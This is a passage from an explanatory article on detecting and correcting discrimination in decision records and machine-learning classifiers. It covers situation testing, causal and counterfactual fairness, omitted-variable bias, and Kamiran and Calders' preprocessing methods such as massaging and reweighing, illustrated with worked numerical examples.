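The labels can also be used to describe who was discriminated against. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the labelled women from the rest, which replaces millions of overlapping rules with a short description. In the German data, with t set to 10 points, one classifier picked out women who had no dependents and wanted small loans. Another picked out women who wanted small loans and were either paying in many instalments or had not lived long at their address. MPI-SWS reports that the difference was at least 10 points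 for 60% of the non-single women.

However, a 10-point difference around one person is weak evidence. Suppose a bank refuses 30% of women and 30% of men at random. With k = 4, the four nearest women would still include more refusals than the four nearest men in about 35% of cases, a difference of at least 25 points each time. A larger k makes such chance differences rarer, but includes people who are less similar to the woman in question.

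Romei, Ruggieri and Turini (2013), in *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation*, added a second stage to account for chance. They applied situation testing to 3,790 applications for Italian research funding to find contexts in which women might have fared worse, then used regression to test whether the differences in those contexts were significant. Regression alone would have tested only a hypothesis about the whole dataset. The method works best when the regression uses applications that were left out of the first stage, because a pattern will usually look significant in the data where it was found.

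Another problem is that the simple distance function gives owning a telephone as much weight as any other yes-or-no fact about an applicant, even one that matters far more to a lender. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns from the data how much weight to give each attribute.

Weighting the attributes can't determine which ones belong in the comparison. In the neighbourhood 10451 example, the lender refused almost everyone who lived there, so an analyst who matches people by postcode finds no evidence of discrimination. If the analyst leaves the postcode out, the test compares Black applicants from the neighbourhood with similar people across the city and reveals the redlining. Whether to include the postcode depends on whether it is a lawful reason for refusing a loan.

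### Testing the employer's excuse

Discrimination law lets a defendant justify an unequal outcome, though Duke Power failed to do so. In an example from *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2013), a transport company can justify requiring its truck drivers to have a truck-driving licence, even though fewer women than men have one.

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009) built this kind of reasoning into a system called LP2DD, described in *Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination*. The system first mines rules from decision records, then applies legal concepts written in formal logic. The longer version of the paper, by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), also covers affirmative action, favouritism and arguments against an allegation of discrimination.

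To check an excuse, LP2DD looks for a lawful requirement that could account for a suspicious rule. Within the rule's context, let r be the protected group's refusal rate, s the refusal rate among people who fail the requirement, and f the share of the group that fails it. For a number p between 0 and 1, the requirement accounts for the rule to degree p if

s ≥ p × r and f ≥ p

The first condition is that people who fail the requirement are refused about as often as the protected group. The second is that most of the group fails it. In an example from the MPI-SWS slides, an employer in New York turns away 58% of women and 81% of people who cannot drive a truck, and 91% of the women cannot drive one. The first condition holds for every p, because 81% is more than 58%. The second holds up to p = 0.91, which is close to 1, so the slides present this as a good excuse.

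These conditions can clear an employer who discriminates openly. If 91 of 100 women cannot drive a truck and nine can, the employer could refuse 58 by turning away all nine qualified women and 49 of the others. The three percentages would not change, and p would still be 0.91. An analyst could detect this only by comparing women who can drive a truck with men who can. The test also assumes that the requirement is legitimate. Under EU law, the employer's means must be "appropriate and necessary" for a legitimate aim, and records of past decisions seldom show whether they were.

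### Berkeley and the two halves of a gap

An excuse may also account for only part of a difference. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. When analysts compared men and women within departments and pooled the results, they found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women. A larger share of the women than of the men had applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

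Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), turned this observation into a way of dividing an acceptance-rate gap, which is the favoured group's acceptance rate minus the protected group's. One of their examples is a fictitious university with two programmes:

| | Women who applied | Women admitted | Men who applied | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 120 (15%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |
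| Computer science | 200 | 70 (35%) | 800 | 360 (45%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 1,000 | 410 (41%) |

The gap is 22 points. Some of it arises because most women chose medicine, which is harder to get into, and some because each programme favours men. To separate the two, one needs the rate at which each programme would have admitted everybody if it had ignored sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues use the midpoint between the men's and women's rates, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The explained part of the gap is then the sum, over programmes, of

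(share of men who chose the programme − share of women who chose it) × fair admission rate

For this university, that gives (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.20 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12 points. The other 10 points are unexplained and match the 10-point disadvantage women face in each programme.

Using each programme's actual admission rate, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, would understate the discrimination, because these rates already contain the bias. Medicine looks more selective than it is because most of its applicants are women and the university marks women down. With the actual rates, the explained part grows to 15.6 points, which includes some of the discrimination against women, and only 6.4 points remain unexplained.

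Using the midpoint also assumes that the men and women in each programme are equally able, and that the bias gets about as many men admitted as it gets women rejected. The midpoint suits a bank, which can lend to everyone who qualifies, better than a university with a fixed number of places.

The overall gap can even be the reverse of the gap within each programme. If the four admission rates stay the same but women and men swap preferences, so that 800 women choose computer science and 800 men choose medicine, the university admits 310 of the 1,000 women and 290 of the 1,000 men. The women's overall rate is now two points higher than the men's, although it is still 10 points lower in each programme. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. A regulator who checked only the totals would conclude that the university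 favoured women.

People have to decide what should count as an explanation, because the calculation can't show this. Žliobaitė and colleagues tested several attributes on a sample of 15,696 US census records, in which more men than women had high incomes. Race explained none of the gap, while working hours and age explained some of it. An attribute called "relationship" explained a great deal, but its values include "husband" and "wife", so it partly records a person's sex. Anyone free to choose the attribute could make much of the gap disappear, so the researchers leave that choice to the law or to experts in the field.

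Leaving out a relevant attribute causes the opposite error. *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives a made-up example in which a college admits 50% of men and 42% of women. Comparing people with similar test scores still leaves gaps of about 7 and 10 points. The gaps disappear only when the comparison accounts for both test score and subject. Žliobaitė and colleagues call the unexplained remainder "bad" discrimination. Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, use a more cautious term, which is sensible because some of the remainder may come from legitimate differences that nobody recorded.

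### Causal paths

Whether the 12 explained points count as discrimination depends on why the women applied for medicine, which the admissions table doesn't show. Most people would not hold the gap against the university if the women simply preferred medicine, but if its own advisers had steered them away from computer science, those 12 points would be discrimination too.

Researchers therefore began to draw causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one path runs from race to college admission through the subject a student applies for, and another runs through the student's postcode. Subject and postcode are both correlated with race and with the outcome, so a statistical test treats them alike. They differ in whether people accept them as reasons for the admission decision.

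Kilbertus and colleagues named the two roles in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017). A resolving variable, such as subject in this example, is one that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as fair. If any path from the protected attribute to the decision avoids every resolving variable, the decision shows unresolved discrimination. A proxy variable, such as postcode, is one whose influence people do not accept. Decisions show proxy discrimination if giving applicants different postcodes would change the pattern of decisions.

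Wang and colleagues built these roles into DiscriLens, a program that displays the groups a classifier may be treating unfairly. It compares acceptance rates among people who match on the resolving attributes and ignores the proxies when matching. In 10451, an analyst who marked the postcode as a proxy would see the redlining that they would miss by comparing neighbours. But users have to assign the roles, and some attributes fit both. A postcode may reveal an applicant's race, but it also indicates house prices, which a mortgage lender has good reason to consider.

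Causal diagrams also allow a more exact definition of the two parts of the Berkeley-style gap. Shingaki and Kuroki (2024) define discrimination through natural direct and indirect effects. In the fictitious university, the direct effect is how much the women's admission rate would rise if the university treated them as men but they kept their own programme choices. The rate would be 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 45%, or 29%, which is 10 points above their actual 19%. The indirect effect is how much the rate would rise if the university still treated them as women but they chose programmes as men do. It would then be 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 35%, or 31%, a rise of 12 points.

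The two effects match the unexplained and explained parts of the gap. Shingaki and Kuroki also propose reporting the share of a total difference that is due to direct discrimination, here 10/22, or 45%. These figures can be read as causal only if no unrecorded factor, or confounder, influences both the programme people choose and the decision they receive. If better-prepared applicants tended to choose computer science, part of the programme's apparent effect would be due to preparation.

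### What would have happened to her as a man?

The causal-diagram methods described so far apply to groups, but a complainant usually wants to know about one decision. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner and colleagues defined a decision as fair to a person if its probability would have been the same had the person belonged to a different protected group, and had everything affected by that membership changed accordingly.

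Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least 40,000 a year, without considering sex. Being a woman lowers a person's pay by 5,000, and a woman who earns 37,000 is refused. The first step is to use what is known about her to infer the background factors that sex does not affect, such as talent and effort. The second is to change her sex in the model while keeping those factors the same, and the third is to recompute her income and the decision. As a man she would have earned 42,000 and got the loan, so the refusal is unfair by this definition.

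Ordinary situation testing would have missed her case because it would compare her with men who also earn about 37,000, and the lender refuses them too. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) combined the two approaches. Their method compares women who resemble the complainant with men who resemble her counterfactual self. The lender refuses these women, who earn about 37,000, and approves these men, who earn about 42,000.

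Alvarez and Ruggieri tried the method on two classification problems, and it found more cases of discrimination than ordinary situation testing did, even when the classifier was counterfactually fair. That can happen because the method compares the people around each version of the complainant as well as the two versions themselves. The higher count does not prove that the method is a better test, because the two methods use different standards. Ordinary situation testing allows a lender to justify a decision by a difference in pay that sex itself produced, while the new method does not and will therefore find more cases.

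The answer also depends on the assumed effect of sex on pay. If being a woman lowered pay by 2,000 instead of 5,000, the complainant would have earned 39,000 as a man, and the lender would still have refused her. Nobody can observe the same person as both a woman and a man, so the figure has to come from a model of how sex affects pay.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025), a longer journal version, extended the method from one protected attribute to several. Tests of one attribute at a time can miss what Romei and Ruggieri call intersectional discrimination, in which the combination of attributes produces a distinct disadvantage. Suppose an employer receives equal numbers of applications from four groups, and hires 70% of older men, 70% of young women, 50% of young men and 50% of older women. The hiring rate is then 60% for both sexes and both age groups. Comparing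 by sex or age alone does not reveal that older women are hired at a rate 20 percentage points lower than older men and young women.

### Can anyone intervene on race or sex?

All these counterfactuals face an old objection from statistics. An experimenter can measure what a drug causes by deciding who receives it, but nobody can assign a person a race or a sex. On a strict view, it therefore makes no sense to speak of the effects of race or sex.

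The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann makes a deeper version of the objection. She argues that where people live, how others treat them and what opportunities they have are part of what race is in a given society, so one could not switch a person's race and leave the rest of the person unchanged. Two applicants who match in every respect except race may therefore not be alike in the way that situation testing requires. For example, a Black applicant and a white applicant with identical grades may have faced very different obstacles in earning them.

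One reply is that an experimenter only has to change what the decision-maker perceives. Joe Collier's test of the program at St George's worked this way, and the 18-point difference in scores was informative without anyone's race or sex having to change. But such a test shows only whether the decision-maker uses race or sex directly, or infers it from a signal such as a name. A lender that ignored race and refused everyone in ZIP code 10451 would pass.

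Kilbertus and colleagues get round the problem in another way, by intervening on the proxy. A person can move house, and a programmer can change the postcode in a file and rerun the model. This answers the objection for systems that rely on a recognisable proxy, but someone must identify the proxy first.

Alvarez and Ruggieri accept much of Kohler-Hausmann's criticism and derive from it a principle they call "fairness given the difference". They let the complainant's other attributes change along with sex or race, so they do not compare her with an otherwise identical man. But their method still has to calculate what she would have earned as a man. A critic who thinks that question has no answer will see the resulting figure of 42,000 as a product of the model's assumptions rather than a fact about the woman the lender refused.

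## How a classifier learns bias from correlated features

Situation testing and its causal successors examine decisions that people have already made. A bank that trains a classifier on those decisions has a further problem, because the classifier will make new ones. The 2008 theorem showed that a rule about a postcode can burden a protected group, but it did not explain why a learning algorithm would settle on such a rule or how much of the old discrimination would carry over. Researchers worked out answers between 2009 and 2016. In most of their examples, nobody intends to discriminate and the algorithm only reduces errors.

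### Labels, samples and missing causes

Most learning algorithms assume that the training records are representative of the people the model will later classify. Calders and Žliobaitė describe three ways this assumption fails in their chapter of *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society* (Custers, Calders and colleagues, 2013).

The labels may be wrong if they are subjective. A prejudiced admissions officer can misjudge whether a student deserved a university place, whereas a failed alcohol test is an objective label because any two observers would agree on it. Labels can also go out of date. In 1979, US women earned 59 cents for every dollar men earned. By 2009 they earned 81 cents, so a model trained on old records would underestimate women's present incomes.

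Wrong labels are hard to notice because developers usually test a model on records from the same source as its training data. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) points out that a model trained on prejudiced decisions would appear to perform well under standard evaluation. Administrators at St George's mistook agreement with the selection panel for proof of quality.

The sample may be skewed even when every label is right. In an example from Calders and Žliobaitė, the police stop young drivers routinely but stop people over 40 only when they look drunk. If 50 of 1,000 young drivers and 10 of 20 women over 40 fail the alcohol test, a model trained on these stops would rate the women ten times as likely to drive drunk, even though every test result is correct. Similarly, Gillis (2022) notes in *The Input Fallacy* that a bank learns whether people repay only if it has lent to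 them, so earlier refusals determine which repayment records exist.

The third problem is that the data may omit a cause of the outcome. Calders and Žliobaitė invent a car insurer with eight customers, three of them high-risk. All three drive aggressively, but the insurer cannot observe driving style. It knows that two of its four men and one of its four women are high-risk, so a model trained on its records may charge men more. A calm man could then pay more than an aggressive woman of the same age with the same car. Such a model uses the protected attribute, sex, as a proxy for driving style, which economists call statistical discrimination. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives a mortgage example. Some borrowers have relatives who would help if they lost their jobs. If such help is more common in one ethnic group, a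 bank that cannot observe it has a financial reason to use ethnicity.

These cases need different remedies. Random stops would correct the police data, and a record of driving style would help the insurer. But with more decisions from a prejudiced admissions officer, a classifier would only learn the officer's prejudice more precisely.

### Choosing the target and the features

Before training starts, developers also make choices that can disadvantage a group. In July 2015, Barocas and Selbst described these choices to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*. The testimony drew on *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), a law review article that was about to appear.

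An employer who wants a model to find "good" employees must first define "good" as something measurable, such as monthly sales or years of service. If women sell as much as men but leave sooner because the company offers no part-time work, a model that accurately predicts years of service will rank women lower, while one that accurately predicts sales need not. The same kind of choice arose in a later health-care case, in which a program predicted patients' costs instead of their illnesses.

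The features may describe one group less well than another. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer who relies on the reputation of an applicant's university. Reputation is a weak indicator of skill, and members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities less often, so the employer overlooks a larger share of the good candidates from those groups. More detailed data would help, but it costs money to collect.

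An accurate feature may also carry the effects of discrimination elsewhere. Gillis distinguishes "biased world" inputs from "biased measurement" inputs. If employers underpay women, a woman's recorded income is a biased world input, because the record is correct but a lender that relies on it passes on the employers' discrimination. If her credit file contains an error, the measurement is biased, and the lender may be able to correct it.

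The hardest cases involve features that predict well and also reveal group membership. Evolv, a company that estimated which employees would soon quit, found that the distance between an employee's home and work was one of the best predictors. Because American cities are segregated, this distance can be closely correlated with race, so Evolv dropped it. Other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strong such a correlation must be before it becomes worrying, or how useful a feature must be to justify keeping it. They call models with this problem "too good" because making them more accurate would not fix it.

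### What happens when a linear model loses S

The obvious response is to delete the protected attribute, S. The effect of doing so can be calculated exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Statisticians have long known this effect as omitted-variable bias. Žliobaitė applied it to discrimination in a short note, *omitted variable bias* (2015), and *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms* (2016) makes the same connection.

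Suppose loan officers have scored past applicants as follows:

score = b₀ + b₁ × income − β × S + noise

S is 1 for the protected group and 0 for everyone else, so β is the penalty for belonging to the protected group. The bank deletes S and fits a straight line to income alone. Standard regression sets the slope of this line to Cov(income, score) / Var(income), where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, and Var is the variance. Substituting the officers' formula for the score gives

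slope = b₁ − β × Cov(income, S) / Var(income)

The noise drops out because it is unrelated to income. If the protected group earns less, the covariance is negative and the slope is steeper than b₁. The model gives income too much weight because a low income is also a sign that the officers may have applied the penalty. Collecting more records does not correct this. The slope equals b₁ only if the officers applied no penalty (β = 0) or income has no correlation with S.

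Take two groups of equal size, with mean incomes of 60 and 50. Let the variance of income across everyone be 100, let b₁ be 1 and let the penalty be 10. The covariance of income and S is then −2.5, and the slope rises from 1 to 1 + 10 × 2.5/100, or 1.25. If b₀ is 0, the average scores are:

| | Favoured group | Protected group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' scores | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Model trained without S | 56.25 | 43.75 | 12.5 |
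| Scores with the penalty shared equally | 55 | 45 | 10 |

Income accounts for 10 points of the officers' gap, and the penalty accounts for the other 10. After the bank deletes S, 2.5 points of the penalty remain.

The deletion also changes who is penalised. A person who earns 50 now scores 43.75 regardless of group, which is 3.75 points more than the officers gave a member of the protected group and 6.25 points less than they gave a member of the favoured group. A member of the protected group who earns 75 scores 75, with no penalty. The model now penalises low income, and the protected group loses on average because more of its members have low incomes.

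### The surviving share

The same reasoning works for any number of features. Let Ŝ be the best linear prediction of S from the other features. When the bank fits its model without S, the regression replaces S in the officers' formula with Ŝ, so the model subtracts β × Ŝ from each person's score. The remaining penalty is therefore β times the difference between the two groups' average values of Ŝ.

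That difference has a simple form. For any quantity, the difference between its average where S is 1 and its average where S is 0 equals its covariance with S divided by the variance of S. The covariance of Ŝ with S equals the variance of Ŝ, because the errors of a regression are uncorrelated with its predictions. The difference is thus Var(Ŝ) / Var(S), which is R², the share of the variation in S that the features can predict. Hence

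surviving penalty = β × R²

In the example, R² is 2.5² / (100 × 0.25), or 0.25, and a quarter of the 10 points survives.

Adding features never lowers R². Suppose the bank adds features that each reveal as much about S as income does, and that are unrelated to one another within each group. With k such features in total, R² is k/(k + 3), so three features preserve half of the penalty, nine preserve 75% and 27 preserve 90%. Even a feature unrelated to creditworthiness contributes if it improves the guess at S, because it then helps to predict the officers' scores and the regression gives it a weight.

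More flexible algorithms have the same problem. If an algorithm learns the average score for every combination of features, the formula still holds, with Ŝ now the probability that a person with those features belongs to the protected group. Such an algorithm can use combinations of features that a linear model would miss, so R² may be higher. The formula assumes that the penalty is the same for everyone, and it applies to scores rather than decisions. If a bank approves or refuses people by applying a cut-off to their scores, the share of the acceptance-rate gap that remains depends on how many people score near the cut-off.

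Calders and Žliobaitė give an invented example in which a lender approved all its European applicants, whose postcodes begin with 12, and refused all its Asian applicants, whose postcodes begin with 10. One of the refused applicants had ten years of work experience, the same as one of the approved Europeans. Postcode predicts ethnicity perfectly in this example (R² = 1), so a model trained without ethnicity can learn to approve postcodes that begin with 12 and repeat every past decision.

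Training a separate model for each group does not remove the bias either, even though neither model uses the sensitive attribute S. In another example, a university accepted women with test scores of 81 and 85, rejected a woman with 75, and accepted a man with 75. A model trained only on the women would learn a higher pass mark than one trained only on the men.

### Does deletion make discrimination worse?

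Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, writes that omitting the sensitive attribute S is likely to "amplify discrimination". In her imaginary society of five natives and five immigrants, the monthly salary is 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. The immigrants average 4 years of education and the natives 6.6. A regression that omits ethnicity gives a base salary of 602 and adds 128 for each year of education, so it underpays people with little education, most of whom are immigrants.

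In this example, omitting ethnicity discriminates far less against immigrants than copying the existing salaries, but more than a third option, which Žliobaitė recommends. The existing salaries differ by 760 on average, of which 260 reflects education and 500 is the ethnicity penalty. The model without ethnicity recommends salaries that differ by 333, so it removes roughly 85% of the penalty and leaves about 73. In the third option, the data scientist trains the model with ethnicity included, so that the regression can measure the penalty separately, and then replaces the ethnicity term with the same constant for everyone. Education keeps its correct weight of 100, and the gap falls to 260.

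Choosing the constant means judging which group's pay was right. A constant of zero would raise immigrants' pay to the natives' level, while −500 would lower natives' pay to the immigrants' level. Žliobaitė suggests an average weighted by group size, as in the last row of the table of loan scores. The method needs the protected attribute for the training records, but not for the people the model is later applied to. It also leaves the 260 unchanged, which is a weakness if prejudice kept immigrants out of school.

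Omitting the protected attribute S can widen the gap between groups when S works in the protected group's favour. In the earlier example, the two groups have mean incomes of 60 and 50. If members of the poorer group are better borrowers than their incomes suggest, by 10 points, a model that uses S gives both groups the same average score. Without S, the model can't account for the poorer group's better record. The slope on income falls from 1 to 0.75, and the poorer group scores 7.5 points lower on average than the richer group.

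### Decision trees with and without S

Kamiran and Calders used four datasets to measure the effect of deleting the sensitive attribute S. They trained decision trees, which sort people through a series of questions about their features, with and without S. They then calculated the gap in acceptance rates between groups for each tree. They call the gap that remains after S is deleted the redlining effect.

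| Dataset | Gap with S | Gap without S | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census of 2001 | 34.91% | 17.92% | −16.99 |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14% | 38.07% | −2.07 |
| German credit | 11.09% | 9.32% | −1.77 |
| Census Income | 16.48% | 16.65% | +0.17 |

Deleting the sensitive attribute S made almost no difference in the Census Income data, which cover 48,842 Americans. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and S was sex. The records still contained the "relationship" attribute, whose values include husband and wife, so a model could often infer sex from it. The Communities and Crimes data describe 1,994 American communities. Kamiran and Calders divided them by the Black share of the population and predicted whether each had a high rate of violent crime. The German file has only 1,000 records, so a change of under two points could easily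 be chance.

In the Dutch census, deletion cut the gap almost in half. The classifier predicted whether a person had a prestigious occupation from features such as age, education and household position, and S was again sex. The formula suggests that these features revealed less about sex than the American ones did, although Kamiran and Calders did not test this. The four results suggest that deletion can help a great deal or hardly at all, and that the only way to find out is to try it.

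The gaps alone do not show how much discrimination survived. In the loan example, 10 of the remaining 12.5 points came from income and only 2.5 from the penalty, and the acceptance-rate gap also combines the two. The Census Income labels also record what people earned rather than an official's decision about them. A model that predicts lower incomes for women may accurately reflect the labour market, and it becomes harmful only when someone uses the prediction to decide who gets a loan or an offer.

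Later tests mostly agree, but they are not fully independent because they reuse the same census records, also known as Adult. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) used these records and reports that removing gender left both accuracy and the difference between men and women almost unchanged for several algorithms. *Fairway* (2020) reports almost no change across five datasets, including Adult, and attributes this to biased labels. By the formula, biased labels are only half of the explanation, because the bias persists without S only if the remaining features also reveal S.

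### Deleting the correlated features too

If other features reveal S, a developer might delete those as well. Kamiran and Calders tested this as a baseline on census data, removing sex, then the feature most correlated with it, then the next, and so on. Each further deletion generally lowered both the acceptance-rate gap and the accuracy. Almost all of their methods for correcting the training data gave a better combination of the two.

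Deleting a correlated feature reduces accuracy because the feature usually carries other information. Calders and Žliobaitė note that a lender that deletes postcodes also loses information about house prices. In the loan example, deleting income would remove the remaining 2.5 points of the penalty. But only a quarter of the variation in income is between the two groups. The rest is within each group, and without income the lender could no longer tell a protected applicant who earns 70 from one who earns 40.

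Deleting the features most correlated with S can also leave bias in place, because many weakly correlated features can together predict S well. Suppose a lender discards every feature whose correlation with S is above 0.2 and keeps 100 features whose correlation is only 0.1. Each predicts 1% of the variation in S. If they are unrelated to one another within the groups, together they predict about half of it, and half of the penalty remains.

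Gillis studied these questions in mortgage lending. She modelled a hypothetical lender that uses machine learning to predict default risk and then sets the price of credit. The borrowers came from a detailed set of mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. She concludes that excluding protected characteristics is ineffective and may increase disparities. She also argues that restricting the algorithm to a short list of approved inputs greatly reduces accuracy and can entrench disadvantage, because those inputs already favour people with conventional credit histories.

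Gillis simulated the defaults in her exercise. She first modelled which applications lenders had rejected, then scaled the rejection rates to match published default statistics, so any prejudice in the lenders' decisions could have entered the simulated defaults. The exercise is still a reasonable demonstration of how a model can recover excluded information from other inputs, but it is a poor guide to how large the effect would be for a real lender.

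### The case for leaving the attribute out

Researchers call the practice of withholding S "fairness through unawareness". As *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) notes, its great advantage is that it is extremely simple to guarantee. An outsider can confirm far more easily that a model has no input for race than that its decisions are fair. Two people with identical recorded features also always receive the same score, which was not true of the applicants at St George's.

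Where officers have penalised a group, omitting S normally removes part of the penalty. The part that survives depends on R², which is not necessarily close to 1. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings* examined this using the health records of more than 7.7 million patients. A redundant encoding is a feature, or a set of features, that repeats the information in S. Machine learning applied to names and addresses guessed patients' race better than the standard method, which also uses surnames and addresses. But the study's further results ran contrary to the theoretical concern that redundant encodings defeat the purpose of withholding race. These results from health records may not apply to a lender that collects postcodes, surnames and purchases.

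The advantages of omitting the attribute apply when a decision is made, and the attribute can stay in the training records. Gillis wants regulators to test the outcomes of lending algorithms rather than restrict their inputs, and testing outcomes by race requires a record or estimate of race. Kamiran and Calders also kept S for training, but preferred a finished classifier that did not use it. They thought it contradictory to use a person's sex to keep decisions from depending on sex, and they warned that an organisation that favoured one group to offset a bias against it might have to defend doing so in court.

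## 2009 to 2012: correcting the training data

A bank that keeps the protected attribute in its training records can use that attribute to remove some of the bias before training a classifier. Kamiran and Calders developed this approach, known as preprocessing, at Eindhoven University of Technology. They published their methods separately in 2009 and 2010, some with their colleague Mykola Pechenizkiy, and collected them in the journal paper that also measured the redlining effect. Because the methods change only the records, an organisation can correct its data once and then train almost any kind of classifier on it.

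### The problem and its assumptions

Kamiran and Calders named their task discrimination-aware classification. The input is a set of labelled records and a protected attribute S with two values. The output should be a classifier that is accurate on new cases and has a low acceptance-rate gap. These aims usually conflict, and three assumptions determine what counts as a good compromise:

- The learning algorithm may use S, but the finished classifier should not.
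- The classifier should accept about the same share of people as the training labels do, since a bank has only so much to lend and a university only so many places.
- The recorded labels are the standard for accuracy, even when they may be biased.

The assumption about accuracy is the hardest to accept. Suppose an employment bureau trains a classifier on past hiring, in which companies systematically favoured white men for board positions. Each time the classifier recommends a woman whom a biased company turned down, the evaluation counts an error. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable here. They argue that any other standard requires a guess about which labels are wrong, and the evaluation would then favour whichever method relied on the same guess. The assumption is easier to defend when the labels are correct and S only stands in for something the bank cannot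 observe, such as help from relatives. In the experiments below, a loss of accuracy therefore means more disagreement with the records, but not necessarily worse decisions.

### Ten job applicants

Kamiran and Calders explain their methods with ten invented applicants. Each applicant's score is the probability of acceptance according to naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence.

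| Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Native | High school | Board | Accepted | 98% |
| Man | Native | University | Board | Accepted | 89% |
| Man | Native | High school | Board | Accepted | 98% |
| Man | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | Accepted | 69% |
| Man | Non-native | University | Healthcare | Refused | 30% |
| Woman | Non-native | University | Education | Refused | 2% |
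| Woman | Native | High school | Education | Refused | 40% |
| Woman | Native | None | Healthcare | Accepted | 76% |
| Woman | Non-native | University | Education | Refused | 2% |
| Woman | Native | High school | Board | Accepted | 93% |

The employer accepted four of the five men and two of the five women, so the acceptance-rate gap is 40 points.

### Massaging: changing labels

Massaging closes the gap by changing some refusals of women to acceptances and the same number of acceptances of men to refusals. It works in five steps:

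1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original records and use it to score everyone. Kamiran and Calders call this classifier the ranker.
2. List the refused women from the highest score to the lowest, and the accepted men from the lowest score to the highest.
3. Calculate M, the number of pairs to change.
4. Change the labels of the first M people on each list.
5. Train the final classifier on the changed records.

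Let d_b be the size of the protected group, d_w the size of the favoured group and d the total. Changing one pair raises the women's acceptance rate by 1/d_b and lowers the men's by 1/d_w, so the gap shrinks by d/(d_b × d_w). Closing it completely therefore takes

M = gap × d_b × d_w / d

pairs. For the ten applicants, M is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10, or 1. The refused woman with a score of 40% becomes accepted, and the accepted man with a score of 69% becomes refused. Three of five applicants of each sex now have a positive label, and the total is still six.

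The ranker picks the people whose outcomes were least certain, since changing their labels should disturb the other patterns in the data as little as possible. It learns from the same biased decisions, but it ranks men and women separately, so a penalty that lowers every woman's score equally does not change the women's order. A penalty that works through a proxy can still change it. For instance, all three refused women in the table had applied for jobs in education, and if the employer undervalued such jobs because women wanted them, the scores would reflect that bias.

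Massaging changes a woman's label from negative to positive without establishing that the employer discriminated against her. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, who adapted situation testing to decision records, proposed changing the labels of the people their test flagged, and repeating this until similar people had consistent labels. Kamiran and Calders thought records corrected this way would probably be more acceptable legally than massaged ones, but doubted that a classifier trained on them would be free of discrimination. Massaging, by contrast, removes the gap between men's and women's rates of positive labels in the training data with the fewest possible changes.

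### Reweighing: changing how much each record counts

Kamiran and Calders considered massaging "rather intrusive" because it alters recorded outcomes. Reweighing leaves the labels alone and gives each record a weight. The weight is the share of people who would have that combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

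Half of the ten applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so accepted women should make up 30% of the records. They make up only 20%, which gives them a weight of 1.5.

| | Actual share | Share if sex and outcome were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted women | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Refused women | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Accepted men | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Refused men | 10% | 20% | 2 |

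The two accepted women now count as three people and the three refused women as two. The four accepted men count as three and the one refused man as two. The weighted acceptance rate is 60% for both sexes.

A decision-tree algorithm adds up the weights wherever it would otherwise count records. Other algorithms multiply the penalty for each training error by the record's weight, so an error about the refused man counts three times as much as an error about a refused woman. The method needs no ranker and has no settings to choose. It became a standard tool. The software toolkit AIF360 includes it, and the city of Amsterdam later tried it in a system for checking welfare applications.

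### Two ways of resampling

For algorithms that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders change the number of records instead. They illustrate this with 40 people, 20 in each group. The favoured group has 12 acceptances and 8 refusals, and the protected group has 8 acceptances and 12 refusals. If group and outcome were unrelated, each of the four combinations would contain 10 people.

Uniform sampling draws ten records at random from each combination, putting each one back after drawing it. Chance therefore determines which people appear more than once and which are left out.

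Preferential sampling uses a ranker to choose which of the original records to delete and which to duplicate. It deletes the two highest-scoring refused members of the protected group and the two lowest-scoring accepted members of the favoured group. It then duplicates the two lowest-scoring accepted members of the protected group and the two highest-scoring refused members of the favoured group. The reasoning, as with massaging, is that discrimination is most likely to have decided the borderline cases.

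In the example of the ten job applicants, preferential sampling deletes the two people whom massaging relabels, the woman who scored 40% and the man who scored 69%. It also duplicates the accepted woman who scored 76% and the only refused man.

### What the correction does to other groups

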